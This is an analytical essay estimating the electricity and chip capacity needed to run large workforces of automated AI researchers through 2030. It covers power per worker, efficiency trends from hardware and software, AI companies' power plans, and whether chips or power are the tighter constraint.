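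Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* assumes much less. It guesses that AI companies use 10% of their computing for experiments, 60% to serve customers and 30% to train the next model. For OpenAI in 2025, 10% would be 165 MW, or 330 kW per core researcher and 37 kW per employee. The article calls these extremely rough guesses, and Chen, who helps decide which projects get chips, is in a better position to know. But even 37 kW is more than the 10 to 20 kW that the median OpenAI researcher's agents probably used for thinking in October 2026.

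### Sharing experiments among a million researchers

If a million AI researchers each had as much research computing as an OpenAI employee did in 2025, they would need 205 GW, about seven times the power required by all the AI chips sold up to then. If each had as much as a core OpenAI researcher did, they would need 1,850 GW. Running at that power all year would use about half of the world's electricity.

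Forecasts of large AI workforces assume far less power per worker than this. Experiments use 3.5 kW per AI copy, or 23 W per human-equivalent worker, in Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, and 67 W per worker in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Both forecasts divide a fixed supply of computing among a very large workforce, so each worker has hundreds or thousands of times less computing than a human researcher has today.

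Experiment power per researcher can fall this much because it depends on how many chips a company has as well as how many its researchers need. Chen and a colleague review all the projects every month or two to decide which get chips, and Chen says some have to go without. When chips become free, other projects take them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to a group of training workloads on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. The company's research power would therefore stay about the same if its number of researchers doubled or halved.

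Much of the work in AI research needs no experiments. When OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026, and technical help and monitoring training runs had grown notably by August. An agent that reviews code, finds a server fault or works on a proof uses little electricity beyond what it takes to run the agent itself. One that monitors a training run doesn't add to the run's electricity use, and may save some by catching a failure early.

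Better tools can also increase the number of experiments. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of its coding agents grew, although the company also had more chips by then. If agents make tests easy to launch, researchers will probably run more of them, including some that are less useful.

When research does need experiments, small ones can often replace large ones. METR expects that checking improvements to inference and to the later stages of training will take fairly little compute. Developers can also test some pretraining ideas at small scale first. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from the NanoGPT speedrun, and many developers have since adopted it for other models. An AI workforce could run thousands of small tests and reserve large ones for the few ideas that pass.

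How much electricity this saves depends on how often small results hold up at larger scale. The maintainer rejected some of the changes METR's agents made because they were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target, and he described most of the rest as fiddling with settings that would be less useful for other models. A company that relied on such results would waste large training runs on ideas that don't transfer.

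However, many researchers can share one large test. A 150 MW run that tests the combined ideas of a million researchers adds only 150 W per researcher. Combining ideas makes it harder to tell which ones helped, so some would still need separate tests.

AI researchers think and run experiments on the same pool of chips. If a project has 1 GW and each researcher needs 125 W to think, a million researchers would leave 875 MW for experiments, enough to run a little over half an H100 per researcher. Three million would leave 625 MW, or about a seventh of an H100 each. Adding researchers therefore reduces both the total amount of experimenting and each researcher's share of it.

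The table combines the power for experiments with the power for thinking, which is taken to be 0.1 to 2 kW. That covers most estimates apart from those based on OpenAI's staff survey. The range for small experiments runs from the low usage of the NanoGPT contributors to the usage of METR's agents at their expenditure horizon. The range for frontier-scale experiments uses OpenAI's ratios for 2025, including its final training runs.

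| Type of work | Experiment power per worker | Total energy per workday | Total power per worker | A million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, review and theory | Under 0.1 kW | 2.4 to 50 kWh | 0.1 to 2.1 kW | 0.1 to 2.1 GW |
| Small experiments | 2.5 to 34 kW | 62 to 860 kWh | 2.6 to 36 kW | 2.6 to 36 GW |
| Frontier-scale experiments | 205 to 1,850 kW | 4,900 to 44,400 kWh | 205 to 1,850 kW | 205 to 1,850 GW |

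A real project would have a mix of these workers, and a few of them could use most of its power. Suppose that 900,000 workers only write and review code and 99,000 run small experiments, all at the low end of their ranges, while 1,000 run frontier-scale experiments with as much computing as OpenAI's core researchers have. The project would need about 2.2 GW, or 2.2 kW per worker, and those 1,000 workers would use 84% of it.

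## How electricity per unit of AI work is changing

The figures so far describe the models and chips of 2025 and 2026. Each year, new chips and software reduce the electricity needed for a given piece of work. But AI developers keep giving their agents harder work, which takes more tokens and often a larger model. Power per worker in 2030 depends on which of these changes is faster.

### Computing per watt

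Chip efficiency has improved the most steadily. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that leading AI chips had doubled their computing per watt about every two years. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second per watt, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 × 10¹².

The efficiency of whole installations has improved a little more slowly. Among AI supercomputers built up to March 2025, computing per watt rose by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, so its computing per watt also rose by about a third a year. At these rates, work that takes 1 kW today would take 710–750 W a year from now.

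Better data center buildings can't save much more electricity, because cooling and electrical losses add just 10 to 20% to the power the computing equipment uses. Eliminating both completely would save at most a sixth of the total.

### The newest chips

A chip writing text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so its computing per watt is a poor guide to how much text it can write per watt. Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, improves memory bandwidth more than arithmetic. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that a Rubin chip has twice the 8-bit and 4-bit throughput of Blackwell and 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the latest Blackwell version. Rubin can also store a model's parameters in about 3 bits each instead of 4. This shrinks Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 GB to 1,090 GB, and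 reading fewer bits from memory should save energy. The loss of accuracy will depend on how the developer compresses the model.

Published estimates of Rubin's advantage per megawatt range from 2x to 30x. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than tenfold over the previous generation on an industry benchmark for agents. The highest estimate comes from Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. In the table, the GB200 and the newer GB300 are racks of Blackwell chips.

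| Rubin compared with | Work | Tokens per second for each user | Gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, July 2026 software | Single requests | Up to 100 | About 2 |
| GB300, July 2026 software | Single requests | 200 | About 4 |
| GB300, July 2026 software | Single requests | 300 | 5.4 |
| GB200, 2025 software | Single requests | 150 | About 10 |
| Previous generation | Industry benchmark for agents | Not stated | More than 10 |
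| GB300 | Recorded coding sessions | Not stated | Up to 30 |

The single requests had 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran them on a pre-production Rubin rack, and Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own tests of Blackwell.

Much of the variation arises because Blackwell's total output drops much more steeply than Rubin's as the speed for each user rises. The GB300 can barely reach 300 tokens a second per user, and the GB200 can't reach it. The 5.4-fold gain therefore reflects Blackwell's poor performance at that speed. The tenfold gain over the GB200 also depends on comparing the new hardware with a GB200 running year-old software.

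The 30-fold figure could partly reflect a real advantage on agent work. Nvidia measured it on AgentX, a test that SemiAnalysis built from real coding sessions. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to do better on this kind of work than on single requests, because it has more memory. But 30 is the highest ratio Nvidia found, and Nvidia published the result before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it.

A two- to fourfold efficiency gain from Rubin over the GB300 seems the safest assumption for a project that can let its agents work at ordinary speeds. A worker that needs 1 kW on a GB300 would need 250 to 500 W on Rubin. The project would get this gain only as it replaced its older chips.

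### Better software on the same chips

Software can also raise the output of chips that a company already owns. The cost comparisons by Ibarra and colleagues make it possible to separate this effect from that of new hardware. At low speeds, Rubin's cost per token was a little under half that of a GB200 running 2025 software, and about two-thirds that of a GB200 running July 2026 software. This implies that the newer software raised the GB200's output by a factor of about 1.4. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.7 at 200 tokens a second, and between 3 and 5 at 150. These figures are rough because CoreWeave supplied the 2025 results and SemiAnalysis the 2026 ones.

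Other reports of large software gains also concern fast service. IT-Online repeats Nvidia's statement that new software made the GB200 up to five times faster in four months on work that needs quick replies. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes a larger gain from multi-token prediction, in which the system proposes several tokens and checks them together. At 150 tokens a second for each user, it cut the cost on a GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, a factor of 21, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that techniques of this type give a gain of only 1.6 to 2 times when chips serve many users at moderate speeds.

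Electricity use per unit of AI work may fall fastest soon after a chip or model is released. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a benchmark of how many coding agents a megawatt can support. It reported that the software settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro had improved almost daily since the model's release. Engineers can't keep finding savings at that rate for years on the same model and chips.

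### Epoch AI's inference index

In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown much faster than its computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

The difference comes from how Epoch AI rates each chip. Its older measure, the H100-equivalent, counts only arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Communication matters because the largest models run on many chips, which have to exchange results for every token. Epoch AI combines the ratings with chip sales to estimate total capacity.

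Most of the 4.6-fold growth came from installing more chips rather than from greater efficiency. Arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If computing per watt also rose by 34 to 40%, the agent work supported per watt rose about 2.4-fold. This is probably the best available estimate of how much recent hardware has helped agents.

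But it covers only one year, and the gain may not recur. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. As bandwidth catches up, arithmetic becomes the limit again, so Epoch AI concluded that capacity for a given model would grow about 3.4-fold a year, no faster than computing power.

### Smaller models and Google's 33-fold fall

Developers also learn to get the same ability from smaller models. Kimi K2.6, for example, roughly matches GPT-5 with fewer active parameters, if Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's size is right. The best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks.

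Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so fast. Electricity use for the same work may not have fallen as much, because prices also depend on profit margins and chip costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023, so hardware alone explains little of the fall in prices.

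In 2025 Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps had fallen 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 Wh. This is one of the few published reductions based on metered electricity. The 0.24 Wh covers all the data-centre electricity used to serve the prompt, but not the electricity used to train the model.

The 33-fold fall is a poor basis for a forecast. It implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh a year earlier, which is 26 times Epoch AI's estimate for a short query to GPT-4o. Google's systems may therefore have been unusually inefficient at the start. Google also took the figure from whichever model served the median prompt, so moving users to a smaller model could lower it sharply without making any model more efficient.

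### More tokens for each piece of work

Agents now do much longer tasks, which offsets some of these savings, and the amount they read can grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step and rereads the whole record every time. After *n* steps, it has read 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, or about 5 million after 100 steps and 20 million after 200. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the reading. Caching reduces the computation needed for each reread but doesn't change this pattern. Clearing the record between tasks limits the growth.

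The coding sessions in Artificial Analysis' benchmark can reach 200 turns and more than 100,000 tokens of context. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens, so a 200-turn session at that average involves about 5.4 million input tokens.

Running several agents on the same task and checking their answers can increase the energy used per success. Suppose a project runs four agents on every task, each with the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks. If their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. The project would double its success rate but use four times the energy, so each success would take twice as much energy as with a single agent. Checking which answer is right would take more energy still. In practice, copies of the same model often fail for the same reason, so the extra attempts raise the success rate by less than this calculation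 suggests.

Developers also tend to use their largest models for the hardest work, and sometimes pay for faster output. Even on Rubin, faster output takes more electricity per token. At 300 tokens a second, the results Ibarra and colleagues report work out to 2.9 Wh per thousand output tokens. A worker who writes 2.5 million tokens per workday would need 7.2 kWh, or an average of 300 W over 24 hours. Raising the speed by a sixth, to 350 tokens a second, would raise the same worker's power by about a third, to about 410 W.

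The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that leading models grew about 4,000-fold in size over seven years, while the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold.

Much of the growth in tokens reflects longer tasks. METR found that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly 4,000-fold over seven years. Tokens per hour of human work so grew about 24-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. Together with the growth in model size, this could have raised the computing needed for each hour of human work 100,000-fold. Chips became only about ten times more efficient over the same period.

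This overstates the trend, because the newest models use only some of their parameters for each token and the earliest ones were very small. But it does show that the best AI systems can use far more electricity than their predecessors to do an hour of human work, even while the price of any given ability falls sharply.

### A fixed ability and the best ability

Ord's main concern is the hourly cost of an agent, which is the cost of a task divided by the hours a person would need to do it. If the tasks the best agents can do become three times longer each year and the cost per task also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. Ord argued that there was moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising exponentially for frontier agents. For any one model, the hourly cost rises steeply on tasks near the limit of the model's ability, because extra spending buys less and less progress.

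In METR's speedrun experiment, each dollar that Opus 4.8 spent beyond its expenditure horizon bought about a thirteenth as much improvement as a dollar spent before it.

Other data suggest lower costs at the frontier. Across successive leading models, the cost of a task of the length that the model completes half the time has not risen relative to the human cost. Among the tasks that models complete, long ones don't cost a larger share of the human cost than short ones. Capping AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slows progress, and the length of task that models can manage still doubles about every three months.

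These findings are compatible with electricity use per task rising steeply near the limit of what each model can do. An old model uses a lot of electricity at its limit, but a newer model can often do the same task with much less. A company can save a lot of electricity by waiting a few months for the newer model, though a company racing to build that model may not want to wait.

An AI workday is a fixed amount of work, so the energy it takes should fall quickly for tasks that models can already do. But research keeps producing tasks that models can only just do. Suppose these harder tasks take 100 W of an AI researcher's 1 kW, and that this stays constant while the other 900 W falls by three-quarters each year. After four years, the routine work takes less than 4 W. Total power has fallen only about tenfold, and making the routine work more efficient would save almost nothing.

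### From 10 million workers to 270 million

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* states that, over the past five years, better algorithms have let a fixed set of chips run more than three times as many AI models each year. It projects that if automated research compressed three years of this progress into one, 10 million digital workers would become 270 million (3 × 3 × 3 × 10 million) in a year without more chips.

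Running more workers on the same chips doesn't change the total power the chips use. If the first 10 million workers each needed 1 kW, the project would use 10 GW. With 270 million workers it would still use 10 GW, or 37 W (0.9 kWh per workday) each. In the article's forecast, chip production keeps doubling each year, giving about 540 million workers a year later. They would need up to 20 GW, or about 14 GW if all the chips were 40% more efficient.

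A threefold efficiency gain each year is plausible for a fixed level of ability. Even the slowest price decline that Epoch AI found was faster than that. If serving software provided a 1.4-fold gain, smaller models and fewer tokens would need to provide a little over twofold. A threefold gain is much less certain for the newest abilities.

80,000 Hours adds that the 270 million workers would be smarter, by more than the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. This is harder to accept, because a developer has to choose how to use better algorithms. It can build a smaller model that does the same work and run more copies, or build a better model of the same size and run the same number. Some improvements help with both, such as software that makes every model run faster. But a project that used most of its progress to make its researchers smarter would have far fewer than 270 million of them.

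The projection also does not include a timeline for the progress. The threefold rate comes from years when the developers' computing also grew quickly, giving them more chips to test new algorithms on. With a fixed set of chips, an automated workforce might struggle to find three years' worth of savings in one year.

### Power per worker in 2030

The projection below starts with 1 kW per worker at the end of 2026, or 24 kWh per workday, which is within the range of earlier estimates for thinking power. It assumes that each year hardware becomes 1.4 times as efficient and software improvements, including smaller models, provide another threefold gain. Together, these reduce the energy needed for a fixed level of ability by a factor of 4.2 each year.

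In the third case, the computing that each workday requires also doubles every year. Tokens per hour of human work have grown about 1.6-fold a year, and the rest of the doubling allows for larger models and more checking. This leaves a net gain of 2.1-fold a year.

| Case | Yearly gain | Power per worker, end of 2028 | Power per worker, end of 2030 | Energy per workday, 2030 | A million workers, 2030 |
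|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4-fold | 510 W | 260 W | 6.2 kWh | 260 MW |
| Hardware and software | 4.2-fold | 57 W | 3 W | 0.08 kWh | 3 MW |
| Partly offset by more computing per workday | 2.1-fold | 227 W | 51 W | 1.2 kWh | 51 MW |

The cases differ by a factor of about 80 by 2030, because small differences in a yearly rate compound. The hardware-only case may underestimate efficiency gains for agents. If capacity per watt kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as it seems to have done in the latest year, hardware alone would reduce power per worker to 30 W.

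The 3 W figure is for an AI worker in 2030 that is no better than one today. Such a worker would use less power than a human brain, which runs on about 20 W, though the brain's power use is not a minimum or a target for computers.

A project would probably want better researchers than that, so the third case looks more realistic. Its result depends heavily on how fast the computing per workday grows, which is uncertain. If it tripled each year, the increase would cancel the whole software gain and leave power at 260 W. If it rose 4.2-fold each year, power would stay at 1 kW.

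These figures cover only the electricity for thinking. Smaller models and better serving software do little to reduce the electricity used by experiments that consist of training runs. If each worker also uses 2.5 kW for small experiments, the low end of the earlier range, and only better hardware reduces that figure, experiments would still use about 650 W per worker in 2030. Total power per worker in the third case would then fall fivefold, from 3.5 kW to about 700 W, even though thinking power would fall almost twentyfold.

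## Whether a growing project would run short of power or chips first

The table shows how much power AI workforces of different sizes would need. Its rows cover most of the earlier estimates: 0.1 to 2 kW for a worker that only thinks, 2.6 to 36 kW for one that also runs small experiments, and over 200 kW for one with as much research computing as an OpenAI employee had in 2025.

| Power per worker | Energy per workday | 1,000 workers | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
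|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 2.4 kWh | 0.1 MW | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
| 1 kW | 24 kWh | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW | 10 GW |
| 10 kW | 240 kWh | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW |
| 100 kW | 2,400 kWh | 100 MW | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW | 1,000 GW |

A thousand workers at 100 kW each would need less electricity than one building at OpenAI's Abilene site. Ten million at 10 kW each would need more than three times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much power one company can get.

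### What one company has

OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW in 2023. Anthropic had 1.4 GW, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

Both companies' spending suggests that these forecasts are about right. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year, as Dylan Patel's figures suggest, spending at that rate pays for 2.7 to 4 GW. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is enough for an average of 3.3 to 5 GW over the year, and companies growing this fast end the year well above their average.

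The figures for later years are plans. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. The company told investors that it had identified more than 8 GW and planned to have 30 GW by 2030, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts Anthropic at 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) totals Anthropic's deals at more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. OpenAI projected only 7 to 8 GW for Anthropic by the end of 2027, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*, but OpenAI was trying to impress investors with its own lead.

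| Company | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 5 to 6 GW | Low double digits | 30 GW by 2030 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | 5 to 6 GW | 7 to 9.5 GW | Over 15 GW in 2028, over 30 GW by the end of the decade |

New deals keep adding to these plans. OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a 3.2 GW site in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*) and has leased a planned 10 GW campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Elon Musk says Anthropic wants another 10 GW from SpaceX (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*), and SpaceX aims to build 10 GW in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*). The two SpaceX figures could largely describe the same capacity, so adding up different companies' plans may count some electricity twice.

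No campus running today comes close to 10 GW. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.5 to 1.7 GW including the building. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed it at 946 MW, behind the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its site estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

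Suppose a company with 5 GW of power gives 20% of it to automated AI researchers. That is 1 GW, enough for a million researchers at 1 kW each. If each one needs more, the company has to give them a larger share, run fewer of them or get more power.

| Company's total power | 20% share | Per worker, 1 million workers | Per worker, 10 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GW (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 380 MW | 380 W | 38 W |
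| 5 GW (low forecast, end of 2026) | 1 GW | 1 kW | 100 W |
| 12 GW (possible for OpenAI, end of 2027) | 2.4 GW | 2.4 kW | 240 W |
| 30 GW (OpenAI's plan for 2030) | 6 GW | 6 kW | 600 W |

The 20% is only an illustration. OpenAI used more than half of its computing for research and training in 2025, and half of 5 GW would give a million workers 2.5 kW each. That would cover their thinking, but only the small experiments that use the least power.

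The companies' totals probably cover only computing equipment, so a 5 GW company would have about 6 GW including its buildings. At 60 to 80% use, it would draw 3.6 to 4.8 GW on average. Together, these corrections lower the 1 kW figure to 720 to 960 W.

### Chips that already have power

Every installed chip already has a power connection. A company that moves chips from serving customers to research therefore needs no new electricity.

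A million workers at 1 kW each need as much power as about 670,000 H100s. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so if its models had been good enough to do the work, it could have grown from thousands of workers to a million without buying more chips or connecting a new building to power.

Running an AI researcher is inference, like answering a customer, so the same chips can usually do either job. Anthropic has software that assigns its work to several kinds of chip across several cloud providers. Forlini reports that this software took years to build. A company with such a system could quickly shift computing to research.

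The main cost is lost revenue. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 imply about $17 million of revenue a year for each megawatt that served users, and Patel puts Anthropic's at up to $50 million. Moving 1 GW to research could therefore cost $17 billion to $50 billion a year, and these companies need revenue to pay for their data centres. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

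A company also can't convert every chip that runs its models, because it doesn't control all of them. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that counting these chips would raise OpenAI's computing by around 25%.

Google could convert more computing from other uses than OpenAI or Anthropic could. According to Epoch AI, it had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, of which its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used between 1 and 2.5 million. Most of the rest served cloud customers or ran other products, such as recommendation systems. Giving DeepMind all of Google's chips would multiply the lab's computing by 1.6 to 4.

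A project can also rent chips that are already running elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. At 1,500 W per H100-equivalent, Colossus 1 draws up to 450 MW, enough for 450,000 workers at 1 kW each. By renting, Anthropic got both chips and power without waiting for construction.

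A lot of such computing was left to rent or buy. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. That reserve won't last long. If the two companies' combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only about as fast as the world installs new chips and the power to run them.

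### Replacing chips within the same power supply

The owner of a data centre with no spare power can still increase its computing by replacing old chips with new ones that do more per watt. Growth is then limited by how many new chips the owner can get, rather than by power.

The gain can be large. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, and Epoch AI's ranking lists the planned site at 1,750 MW of computing equipment. The table compares this site with three already running.

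| Site | Power of computing equipment | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.8 million |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.2 million |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.2 million |
| New Mexico (OpenAI, planned for 2028) | 1,750 MW | 5,104,000 | 2.9 million |

A gigawatt in New Mexico would power 2.4 times as much computing as a gigawatt in Abilene. If an AI worker's output rises in proportion to computing, a worker that needs 1 kW in Abilene would need about 420 W in New Mexico.

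Companies sign contracts that allow for this kind of replacement. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. If computing per watt keeps rising 1.4-fold a year, chips installed after five years will do 5.4 times as much computing on the same electricity.

Replacing old chips with newer ones makes most sense when power is scarcer than chips. If chips are scarcer, a company does better to keep its old ones running and put the new ones in another building. Anthropic's decision to rent Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, suggests that older chips are still worth running. Removing them would have made room for more efficient chips, but someone would have had to obtain those first.

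Whether power or chips become the limit for a fleet that keeps its old chips depends on rates of growth. Each year, the growth in the power it needs equals the growth in its computing divided by the gain in efficiency. The world's AI computing grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI. With a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, the power needed to run it grew about 1.9-fold. Power becomes the limit if data centres connect it more slowly than that; otherwise, chips do.

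### Which was scarcer in 2025 and 2026

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the strongest claim that power is scarcer than chips. It argues that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already have, which makes access to advanced chips a secondary concern. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, new sites wait up to seven years for power.

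New power plants also take a long time to connect. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 but 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. With a 55-month wait, a plant that applied today would connect in mid-2031. SemiAnalysis forecast that the United States would add less than 10 GW of gas power a year in 2026 and 2027, with larger additions only from 2028. The world's AI chips needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so 1.9-fold growth would add 27 GW in 2026. About 20 GW of that would be in the United States if its share were three-quarters, as Epoch AI found for AI supercomputers. New gas plants could supply less than half of that 20 GW, and the rest would have to come from other new plants and spare grid capacity.

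Some large sites have also fallen behind schedule. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total facility power during 2026. By the end of November, Colossus 2 and the Indiana site had done so. Abilene probably had too, because its 824 MW of computing equipment implies a total of about 1.15 GW under Epoch AI's higher allowance for the building. The fourth-largest site, Meta's Prometheus, had 676 MW of computing equipment, or about 950 MW in total under the same allowance. These delays are limited evidence of a power shortage, because late chips and many other problems can also delay a site.

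The most direct evidence about chips is that, according to Epoch AI, demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, even though output was growing very fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Running those chips would take 1.7 GW at the efficiency of Colossus 2. Buyers would have little reason to take so many chips if they expected them to sit idle for years.

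An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two, so a shortage of any of the three can limit the supply of finished chips. Memory doesn't seem to have fallen behind, since the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing faster than their computing power. But that comparison covers only finished chips, so it doesn't show how many more manufacturers could have made with more memory or packaging.

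Other signs of scarcity don't show whether chips or power ran short. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand, although the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. All three are signs of too few working chips in powered buildings, which either shortage would cause.

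Installation times provide a little more evidence. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning from it. By late 2025 it said this took weeks. At least at CoreWeave, chips didn't sit long without electricity once they arrived. But a cloud company may delay delivery until a building is ready, and the unused chips would then be in a warehouse or at another company.

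A rough test is to compare the power needed by all AI chips sold worldwide with the capacity of data centres in operation. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI power capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. At 1.9-fold growth a year, the chips sold by the end of November 2026 would need about 54 GW. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 20.4 GW of facility power. In September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. If that share still held and other sites were equally efficient, about 46 GW was running worldwide. By this estimate, the chips in operation were about three months behind the chips sold, no longer than a normal delay for shipping and installation.

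So there's no clear sign of a growing stockpile of chips without power. But the test depends heavily on the database's 44% share of the world's AI computing, which has probably risen as Epoch AI has added sites. If the share is now half, the running total is 41 GW and the delay is five months. That would make CSIS's claim about the cloud companies somewhat more plausible.

Costs also give companies a reason to secure power early. Investors lent $34.5 billion to buy just over 1 GW of Google TPU systems for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Loans for the buildings and power connections for 1.43 GW of computing equipment came to $15.2 billion, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's $30 billion Georgia site costs about $9 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that the total doesn't include the chips. Since the chips for a site cost roughly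 three times as much as the site and lose value as better ones appear, idle chips waste much more money than idle power. A well-run project would therefore secure slightly more power than it needs, and would run short of chips more often than of power.

On balance, chips seem to have been a little scarcer than power for the leading developers in 2026, though power often determined where and when they could build. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's is on course to more than triple in 2026. Both rates are well above the 1.9-fold growth needed to run the world's new chips. This shows that a rich and determined company can get power, but it is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because some of the growth came from taking over sites that others had built.

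### Many sites instead of one

A workforce of AI researchers doesn't have to be in one place, so it can use many power connections that would each be too small to power all of it.

A single large training run is harder to divide between sites. In conventional training, the chips combine their results at every step so that they all update the same model. If two sites train a trillion-parameter model and exchange full updates at two bytes per parameter, each site sends the other 2 terabytes at every step.

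AI researchers mostly need to send each other text and code. If each of a million workers writes 2.5 million tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, they would produce 10 terabytes a day, as much data as two and a half of those exchanges. Most of it would never leave the site where the worker wrote it.

The smallest useful unit of computing is also much smaller for automated researchers. One of the 72-chip racks in Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 needs about 185 kW, including its share of the building's power use, and can run many agents at once. A gigawatt would supply about 5,400 such racks, which a project could put wherever it found power.

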